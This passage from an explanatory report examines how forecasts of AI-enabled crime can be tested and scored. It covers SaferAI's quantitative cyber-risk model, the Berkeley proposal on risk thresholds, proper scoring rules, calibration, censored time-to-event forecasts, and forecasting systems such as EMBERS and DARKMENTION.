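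The wording about financial firms has a drawback, because it asks about documented cases and attackers' use of AI often stays secret. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that at least three such thefts will happen and thinks that, if they do, there is a 40% chance that public evidence of AI use will emerge for three of them. That forecaster should forecast 36%. If the forecaster gives both numbers, readers can see whether a "no" in 2028 counts against the forecaster's view of criminals or only against the estimate of how much becomes public.

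## Can risk models give numbers that later data could test?

A risk model splits a forecast into smaller estimates, such as how many offenders there are and how often they succeed, and combines them into a total. Researchers could test each estimate against later data, as well as the total. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one of the first such models for AI misuse in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI.

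### Four numbers multiplied

The core of the model is one formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An "attacker" can be a person or a whole gang. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
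| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 86 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $104 million |

If AI raises each of four factors by a fifth, the total damage more than doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. Someone who tracked only one factor might mistake the increase for chance variation. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates every factor by a fifth will report about twice the true damage.

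### Building the baseline

Murray and colleagues first combined types of attacker, target and method. They kept the combinations that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best unit, and two involve sabotage of electricity networks.

They then estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. Their fullest example is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers work in groups of about ten as partners of a larger ransomware gang. They enter through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data and then encrypt it.

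Nobody has counted these groups, so the team started by assuming there were 700 partners worldwide. It assumed that about 200 of them were groups of ten and that 40% of those attacked firms of this size. Of the remaining 80, it assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40. Three separate calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per group a year, and the team chose 200.

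For the chance of success, the team listed the steps of the attack, much as a crime script does, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the attacker had got that far. Nine steps could fail, and multiplying their chances gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the rest is the average ransom, since about 30% of victims pay roughly $550,000 each. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

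10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

### Benchmark scores as a measure of AI

To estimate how much AI adds, the experts needed to know how good the AI was, so Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of about 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench contains about 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. They would ask an expert to suppose that an AI could solve a certain task and every easier one, and then to estimate, for example, the group's chance of breaking in.

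Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best result on BountyBench at the time came from an OpenAI system that found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The risk modelers added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. It had actually found two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

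A computer then combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times (100,000 for the ransomware scenario) produces a spread of possible totals.

### Nine experts and a language model

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine made estimates for only the small-firm ransomware scenario. They worked in two rounds with a group discussion in between, a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with a lowest and highest plausible value for each.

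The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no upper limit. They also disagreed about how the crime works. Some argued that AI can't remove the barriers to joining a ransomware gang, because one gang, LockBit, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang by using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

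Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

Covering all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so the team tested a language model as a substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. On the scenario that the human experts had also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, an estimator who halves the number of groups, the attempts and the damage ends up with an eighth of the total. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much higher than the model's, in places more than ten times as high.

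Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, because matching human experts does not show that an estimate is accurate. The five simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model simulated them all. For the other eight scenarios, the estimated effect of AI comes entirely from this method, with one human expert checking for implausible values.

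### Higher risk in seven of nine scenarios

With the best AI of 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The language model argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the simulation calculates the average as:

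average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the baseline has 10 groups as the most likely number, 1 as the lowest and 40 as the highest, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10 and estimated damage falls by about a quarter.

The table gives the language model's most likely values for the small-firm ransomware scenario. The last column is for an AI that can solve both benchmarks.

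| | Without AI | Best AI of 2025 | Benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
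| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

None of these values doubles, but multiplying them as in the baseline, with ransoms included and the other four steps unchanged, raises estimated yearly damage from about $100 million to $250 million and then $550 million. The chance of running malicious code falls slightly in the last column, which makes no sense because the better AI can do everything the weaker one can.

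The simulation's most likely total for the same scenario is $103 million with the best AI of 2025 and $196 million with the benchmarks solved. These figures are lower than the averages because a few very high totals pull up the average but not the most common value. Comparing $103 million with the $102 million baseline would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference, because the team calculated the two figures in different ways. Anyone forecasting from this model has to state which kind of figure they use.

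Murray and colleagues write that the results are illustrative and not a forecast. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the numbers can help people compare risks and see whether those risks are rising or falling.

### Which factors the records could test

| Factor | Existing evidence | Could it test the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Police operations, such as the one that found about 190 LockBit partners | Only occasionally, and for one gang at a time |
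| Attempts per group | Counts that may include every automated probe, such as 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 | No |
| Chance of success | Investigations of attacks that somebody noticed | Hardly, because failed attempts mostly go unrecorded |
| Damage per success | Yearly surveys of victims by the security company Sophos | Yes, roughly |

Records of successful attacks can't separate the number of attempts from the chance of success. If AI doubled a group's attempts from 200 to 400 a year and halved its chance of success from 6.4% to 3.2%, the records would still show about 13 successes a year.

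The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year. Ransomware gangs claimed 600 to 800 attacks a month in early 2025, so the scenario covers less than 2% of claimed attacks. To test the baseline directly, someone would have to sort those claims by the size of the group, the size of the victim and how the attackers got in.

The team did make one rough check. In the baseline, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to about 3,000 ransomware partners, that is $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and the figure of 3,000 partners is the team's assumption.

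Changes in proportions would be easier to test. The language model predicts that the number of groups that break in through software flaws will rise from 10 to 18. Unless other methods grow as fast, the share of victims who blame an exploited flaw should rise above the 29% that Sophos found in 2025 for firms of about this size. The risk models also predict that more groups will attack small firms but hardly any more will attack large ones. The typical victim should therefore have fewer employees than the average of 228 reported in early 2025 by Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases.

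Neither test requires victims to recognise that AI was used, which is useful because ransomware victims rarely do. But other causes, such as police pressure on gangs that attack large firms, could produce the same changes.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, accept that AI risk models are hard to validate because data are scarce. They point out that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures showed none, the error would be easy to see. A doubling would be much harder to detect. In Sophos's surveys, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell from $2.73 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025, so ordinary year-to-year variation could hide a substantial effect of AI.

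### Has AI now solved the benchmarks?

The study gives estimates for an AI that solves both benchmarks, and such an AI may already exist. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench. By autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 puzzles that Anthropic ran. The best score on the BountyBench leaderboard was still 12.5%, but the leaderboard was out of date. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos Preview as near expert level at the kind of work BountyBench tests, so the strongest AI of late 2026 has probably solved Cybench or come close, and may be near the top of BountyBench. But a general description of skill doesn't prove this, and the study's condition refers to specific tasks. For Cybench, the AI must solve the puzzle ranked 38th of 42 in difficulty, so it could meet the condition without solving the four harder ones.

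Even if an AI has met the condition, damage in 2026 or 2027 would not cleanly test the estimates. They assume that every attacker in the scenario can use the AI without restrictions and that defences stay as they were. But AI companies ban accounts they catch hacking, and defenders fixed a surge of software flaws in 2026. If damage stayed low, nobody could tell whether the experts had overestimated the AI or the safeguards had worked.

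A fairer test would begin when an AI that anyone can download solves both benchmarks, since criminals could then use it without a company's permission. The test would also need narrower estimates. The 90% range for yearly damage in the small-firm scenario runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion with the best AI of 2025 and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with the benchmarks solved. Any result between $30 million and $1.7 billion would fit both ranges.

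### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the benchmarks provide little evidence about some of the factors. Amateur phishing had the largest estimated rise, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people. The team linked ransom size to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption, but admitted that the link is probably weak. The team replies that no data connect any test score directly to harm. Controlled trials with real attackers would be better evidence, but they are expensive, sometimes impossible, and limited to AI that already exists. Benchmarks at least let experts reason about future systems.

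Another objection is that the model treats the parts of an attack as separable. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps worked. But the model allows a step only to succeed or fail, so an attacker who breaks in noisily counts the same as one who breaks in unnoticed. It also leaves out the decisions made between steps, which AI agents have begun to take over. Murray and colleagues reply that the benchmarks' longer tasks require some planning, and that simple steps keep the number of estimates manageable.

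The four main factors also affect one another. If AI doubles the chance of success, the higher profits may attract twice as many groups, which would quadruple the damage. If firms respond by patching faster, the chance of success may return to its original level. The team expects attackers to adopt AI before defenders do, so it left defences out of the model, but says they could be added later.

Nine volunteers are a small group, and the experts who reviewed the baselines may have stayed close to the numbers they were shown. The team defends expert judgement by pointing to its long use in nuclear safety. Publishing every estimate lets critics identify the exact number they dispute, which they couldn't do with a verdict of "high risk".

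The team concedes that its method can't handle new kinds of attack. The method multiplies the number of attackers and attempts without AI by an expected increase. For an attack nobody has ever made, both numbers are zero, so the result is also zero unless an analyst invents the starting figures. The model is better suited to forecasting the growth of a known crime than the arrival of a new one.

### The Berkeley proposal

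A month later, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a related approach to a different problem, deciding when an AI system has become too dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the limits that AI companies set for themselves. Most companies treat risk as yes-or-no and rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few use numbers. Magic, which builds AI for programming, set its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a limit based on doubling an attacker's productivity, but later dropped it.

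Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability attached to each. For AI-assisted phishing, the variables include how believable the messages are, how skilled the offender is, how many messages the filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

Suppose, for example, that analysts see a 30% chance that AI has doubled the success rate of phishing. A survey then finds that the number of victims has risen by half. If they think this result had a 60% chance if AI had doubled the success rate and a 20% chance if it had not, their estimate should rise to 56%:

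(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.56

SaferAI's model is also a Bayesian network, but a simplified one. It calculates the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but can't work backwards from one step's success to the chance of another. The Berkeley proposal would allow such reasoning and includes defenders from the start, but it needs more data. Jackson and colleagues warn that much of the available data comes from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell protection. The same concern applies to SaferAI's baseline, which relies heavily on these companies' reports. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a single threshold because they see how much risk is intolerable as a question for society, not a statistical one.

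One of their suggested tests comes close to scoring a forecast. Analysts would give the network only the data available before a known event, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and see whether it predicts the event. But people who build a network after the event already know what it should predict. In a stricter version, analysts would save a dated copy of the network each January and compare its probabilities with the following year's incidents.

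## How should a forecast of AI crime be scored?

A forecaster can turn most worries about AI crime into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI agent's ransomware attack will close a hospital in 2027. Judges apply the resolution criteria and record the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A scoring formula then compares that outcome with the forecaster's stated probability.

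### Two formulas that reward honesty

For a single forecast, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score for a set of forecasts is the average.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

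−ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.11 and a forecast of 10% scores 2.30. Lower is again better, but there is no upper limit. Some researchers reverse the sign, and others add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score, so it helps to check which version published figures use before comparing them.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crime is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

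q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, so the total is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and 0.25 by saying either 10% or 50%. The expected logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives short proofs of both results.

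Simpler formulas can reward dishonesty. If the score were just the gap between the forecast p and the outcome o, with lower scores being better, a forecaster who believed 30% would have an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4p and would do best by calling the crime impossible (p = 0). Earthquake researchers had a similar problem with a betting-based score for ranking models. Serafini and colleagues proved that when three or more models were compared, a model could get a better expected score by moving away from the others' average than by forecasting the true probability.

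### Eight forecasts, marked

The forecasts and outcomes in this table are invented.

| Forecast for 2027 | Probability | Happened? | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI counts more than 30,000 AI-related complaints | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Fraudsters steal at least $10 million through one faked video call | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Thieves pass a bank's face check with deepfakes and take $1 million | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
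| Scammers poison a model's training data to promote a fake investment | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| An AI agent runs a ransomware attack and collects the ransom | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| An AI agent's ransomware attack closes a hospital | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| An attacker uses a driverless car as a weapon | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| A gang kills someone with a drone that finds its own target | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
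| **Average** | | | **0.15** | **0.44** |

To judge whether 0.15 is good, compare it with a forecaster who knows only the base rate. Suppose 25% of similar questions came true in earlier years. Someone who answered 25% to all eight would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.70. The skill score expresses the improvement as a fraction:

1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.40

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate, and a negative score is worse than the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters answered the same questions, since easy questions raise everyone's score. They add that a skill score is not strictly proper, although the gain from gaming it becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

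The lead over the base rate averages 0.10 per question, but it varies so much between questions that its standard error is about 0.11, so it could easily be luck. If the pattern continued, the lead would be two standard errors above zero after about 37 questions.

The calibration table groups the same forecasts by stated probability.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
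|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

None of these shares matches its forecast, but none could have come close with so few forecasts. If two events each have a true chance of 70%, exactly one of them will happen 42% of the time.

The Brier score also splits into three parts, which separate a forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the questions:

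Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who knew only that three of the eight events would happen and answered 37.5% every time. Discrimination is how far the shares in the table spread around 37.5%, which shows how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that did not. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares. The score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration, which here is 0.234 − 0.109 + 0.025 = 0.150.

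### Why rare crimes are hard to score

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose a crime has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 25%. Over many such cases, the Brier score favours the forecaster who said 0%, because 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that this goes against common sense, since the forecaster who said 25% gave a reasonable warning and the other ruled out something that does happen. Under the logarithmic score, a 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty the first time the crime occurs. This usefully discourages false certainty, but one careless zero would also outweigh years of good forecasts, so a tournament should accept only answers between, say, 1% and 99%.

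Forecasters can also look good by expecting nothing to happen. The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament of 2022–23, run on the forecasting website Metaculus, included 31 yes-or-no questions with clear answers, 30 of which were "no". Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) report in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* that the forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 28 of the questions. Always answering "no" would have been right 30 times, and always forecasting 3% would have earned a near-perfect Brier score of 0.03. Brooks and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions about spectacular attacks and more about quantities that vary along a scale.

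It takes many forecasts to catch an error in a small probability. Suppose a forecaster says 5% again and again, but the true rate is 10%. After n independent forecasts, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ n). The gap of five percentage points equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.09 ÷ 0.05² = 144

Of 144 events forecast at 5%, about 7 should occur if the forecasts are accurate, and about 14 if the true rate is 10%. A cautious judge might reject the forecasts after seeing 13 or more. The judge would then wrongly reject accurate forecasts about 3% of the time, and would fail to detect a true rate of 10% about 30% of the time. An institute that settles 40 questions a year, ten of them with forecasts near 5%, would take more than 14 years to collect 144 such forecasts.

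Forecasts of rarer events are much harder to tell apart. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.033%, using 10,000 cases. They could prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occurred, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. Even if 0.1% were exactly right, they would expect about ten events and could prefer that forecast only about one time in five.

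Forecasts about AI crime are also rarely independent, because one powerful new model could lead to several crimes in the same year. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.02, 144 forecasts would contain about as much information as 37 independent ones. Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock and co-authors, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years, but only 199 events. That is plenty for comparing forecasters with one another, but it provides far less information about how often events given a 5% chance happen.

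Asking about more common events that come before the rare one is a better use of limited time. An institute worried about AI-run attacks on hospitals could ask how many attacks on organisations of any kind will involve an AI agent, and how many hospitals will report an attempted attack.

### What 1,514 intelligence forecasts showed

A Canadian study shows that security agencies can score their analysts' forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions of these reports, the analysts gave probabilities using nine values from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

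Two experts from outside the division then found out what had happened. They judged separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. The final sample contained 1,514 forecasts.

| | Canadian analysts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| Discrimination | 0.182 | 0.109 |
| Miscalibration | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.150 |

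The forecasts fell on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. For instance, events the analysts called 75% likely tended to happen more often than that. Moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the scale cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to under five. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to copy this correction without studying their own forecasts first. The correction would be dangerous for rare crimes because it changed every 10% forecast to 0%.

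The researchers excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts because they were worded too vaguely to tell whether they had come true. When they put these back in with partial marks, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found good calibration and the same underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words. However, Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that much of that accuracy is lost when readers decide for themselves what the words mean.

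The analysts' record is impressive, but it may not carry over to AI crime. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, so these were not rare events. The forecasts also covered about a year at most and mainly concerned governments and movements that specialists had followed for years. Forecasters of new crimes must predict rarer events over longer periods, and the offenders hide.

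### When the question is "when?"

Many forecasts in this field are about when a crime will first appear, and some of those crimes will not have appeared by the time the forecasts are scored. Leaving those forecasts out can badly distort the score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten crimes a 90% chance of appearing by the end of 2029, and four appear. The forecaster's Brier score is an excellent 0.01 if only those four are counted, but 0.49 if all ten are, which is much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

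Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, because the record stops before some of the events occur. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes keeping the forecast for every date up to the cut-off, merging all later dates into a single outcome, "not yet", and then applying an ordinary proper score.

A forecaster could give, for each year, the chance that the first case will have come to light by the end of that year. The scorer would then calculate a Brier score for each year that has passed and average the scores.

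| Known by the end of | Forecast | Squared gap if the first case came in 2028 | Squared gap if none had come by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2029 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| **Average** | | **0.16** | **0.22** |

The forecaster should also assign some probability to the crime never happening. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) mostly assumes that the event will eventually happen and treats the possibility that it won't as an extension. That assumption is reasonable for many subjects but not for crimes. The yearly method handles the possibility of "never" easily because "later" and "never" both count as "not yet". It also prevents forecasters from quietly moving a threat to the next report, as happened with crimes involving augmented reality lenses, because each year without a case adds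 to the penalty.

The method works only if the reason for stopping the record is unrelated to the crime. A cut-off date fixed in advance meets this condition. The condition fails if an institute stops watching for a crime because it seems to have died out or because victims have become reluctant to report it.

### When the question is "how many?"

For a yearly count, a forecaster can give a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery proposed an interval score for such forecasts:

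score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the true figure falls outside it

Here α is the chance that the true figure falls outside the range. For an 80% range it is 0.2, so each unit by which the true figure misses the range adds 10 points. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% range of 25,000 to 60,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2027, and forecaster B gives 35,000 to 40,000. If the true figure is 38,000, A scores 35,000 and B scores 5,000, the widths of their ranges. If it is 45,000, A still scores 35,000 but B scores 5,000 + 10 × 5,000 = 55,000. Forecasters gain from narrow ranges only if the true figure usually falls inside them.

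Epidemiologists face the same task when they forecast hospital admissions. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains the weighted interval score, which combines several ranges for the same figure. The score can be split to show how much of the total comes from wide ranges, from forecasting too low and from forecasting too high. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in that field. *EpiFlow* also measures coverage, or how often the true figure falls inside the range. Over many forecasts, an 80% range should contain the true figure about 80% of the time.

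These scores are in the same units as the count, so a crime with 60,000 complaints would far outweigh one with 600 in an average. To prevent this, an institute can divide each score by the score of a simple rule, such as "last year's figure plus last year's growth", and average the ratios.

### Scoring a ranking

A ranking has no probabilities, but it can still be scored if it is meant to show which crimes are more likely. The scorer pairs each crime that became common with each one that didn't, then calculates the fraction of pairs in which the ranking placed the common crime higher. A tie counts as half. A score of 1 means the ranking got every pair right, and a random order would score 0.5 on average.

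The UCL workshop ranked crimes by concern instead of likelihood, but its three levels can still illustrate the method. Of its 20 crimes, eight are now common and 12 are not, which gives 96 pairs of one common and one uncommon crime. The workshop ranked the common crime higher in 33 pairs, lower in 33 and level in 30, which scores 0.50 when ties count as half. The workshop's achievability ratings, which are clear for 12 of the 20 crimes, score 0.83. The Canadian analysts scored 0.94 on essentially the same measure.

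The measure ignores how far apart the forecast probabilities are. A forecaster who gave a 2% probability to every crime that later appeared and 1% to every other crime would get a perfect score while badly underestimating the danger.

### Lists, and the crimes nobody listed

A list of expected crimes can contain false alarms and leave out misses. Two fractions capture this:

- **Precision** is the share of listed crimes that appeared.
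- **Recall** is the share of the crimes that appeared which were on the list.

Suppose a panel lists 20 crimes and eight of them appear. A separate group, which hasn't seen the list, records 16 new crimes over the same period, including those eight. The panel's precision is 40% (8 of 20) and its recall is 50% (8 of 16). Without the separate group, nobody would know about the eight crimes the panel missed.

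EMBERS, a system that forecast protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries from 2012, had this kind of independent check. Analysts at MITRE compiled a monthly list of events from newspapers, and scorers compared it with the warnings that EMBERS had already sent. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the third year the system's recall was 79% and its precision was 87%. EMBERS also made almost twice as many completely accurate forecasts in 2013 as a model that extended recent rates.

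The list of misses helped the team find faults in EMBERS. The system failed to forecast the sudden growth of Brazil's protests in March 2015, partly because the developers had made its Portuguese date-reading rules by translating the Spanish ones. But protests are easier to forecast than crimes because organisers advertise them. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of the alerts came from the part of the system that looked for announced events.

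The closest precedent for crime is CAUSE, a cyberattack forecasting programme launched in 2016 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015) set out the plan. Each warning would state a probability, the type of attack, the attacker, the target and the time. The government team would supply a new list of real attacks every month. Scoring would include a version of the Brier score, partial credit for incomplete warnings, and how many days each warning came before the first report. Recall was supposed to rise from 50% to 80% over three phases, while the share of false warnings fell from under 50% to under 10%.

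*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes one system built for the programme. It monitored more than 400 hacker forums and markets for mentions of particular software flaws, and learned which mentions tended to come a few days before attacks on two real companies. A warning counted as correct only if an attack of the predicted type came on the predicted day, and each attack could match only one warning. The system beat a simple base-rate forecaster in 14 of 17 tests, on a measure combining precision and recall.

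The details are less flattering. The table adds up nine of those tests, covering a defence company from July to September 2017.

| | DARKMENTION | Base-rate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 174 | About 73 |
| Attacks correctly forecast, out of 113 | 41 | About 21 |
| Precision | 24% | 29% |
| Recall | 36% | 19% |

DARKMENTION caught more attacks mainly because it sent more than twice as many warnings, though a slightly smaller share of them were right. A security team could still prefer it if missing an attack is much worse than checking a false warning. The programme's own scoring allowed more leeway on dates, so these figures can't be compared directly with its targets.

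Compiling the list of real attacks was also harder than expected. Robert Rahmer, who ran CAUSE, told Daly (2019) that security teams classified incidents so subjectively that turning their records into a consistent list was quite challenging.

A panel could attach a probability to each AI crime on its list, and the institute could add a fixed penalty for each crime the panel missed. The size of the penalty determines how long a list should be. If it is 0.9 on the Brier scale, the expected penalty for a crime with probability q is 0.9q if the panel leaves it out and q(1 − q) if the panel lists it at probability q. Listing has the lower penalty only when q is above 10%, so a panel doesn't gain by listing every crime it can imagine. The institute also needs a dated list of known crimes, or panels will score well by forecasting crimes that already exist.

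### When a warning prevents the crime

The hardest objection to scoring is that people may act on a warning and prevent the crime, which makes the forecast look wrong. Grundy and colleagues considered this the best outcome. Muthiah and colleagues saw the same possibility with protests, because organisers may cancel if the government addresses their grievance in time. Suppose a forecaster gives a fraud an 80% chance of appearing, and banks prevent it by delaying suspicious payments in response. The forecast still gets a poor Brier score of 0.64.

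One remedy is to forecast attempts instead of successes. The records used to test DARKMENTION included malicious emails that security software had detected, so an attack counted even if it did no damage. A forecast about cloned voices could likewise include calls that bank staff refused to act on. This fails when a safeguard makes criminals stop trying.

Forecasters can also include the likely response in their estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the fraud has a 60% chance if banks do nothing and a 15% chance if they delay payments, and that each response is 50% likely. The overall forecast should be 37.5%. Stating the 60%, 15% and 50% separately is better because judges can then score the forecast about the banks as well as the fraud forecast that matches what the banks did. If the banks delay payments and no fraud appears, the 15% forecast scores 0.02 and the 60% forecast is not scored.

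These conditional forecasts have serious limits. A forecast is never tested if its condition isn't met, so when action is nearly certain, a forecaster could exaggerate the danger of doing nothing without hurting their score. The condition may also be only partly met, for example if half of the banks delay payments. Mandel and Barnes excluded conditional forecasts, although these made up 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports.

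A conditional forecast also does not measure a safeguard's effect, because governments tend to act when a threat is already serious. In the invented example below, serious and mild threats are equally likely.

| | Serious threat | Mild threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the safeguard | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the crime without the safeguard | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of the crime with the safeguard | 50% | 5% |

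The safeguard nearly halves the risk whether or not the threat is serious. But an honest forecaster who doesn't know how serious the threat is should give the crime a 41% chance if the government adopts the safeguard and a 26% chance if it doesn't, because the government is more likely to adopt it when the threat is serious. A minister who concluded from these forecasts that the safeguard raises the risk would drop a measure that works.

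An experiment can separate the two. If a banking association can brief only half its members at first, it could choose them by lottery and compare attempted and successful frauds in the two groups over the next six months. This would test the warning and the safeguard together, but only for crimes common enough to show a difference in that time.

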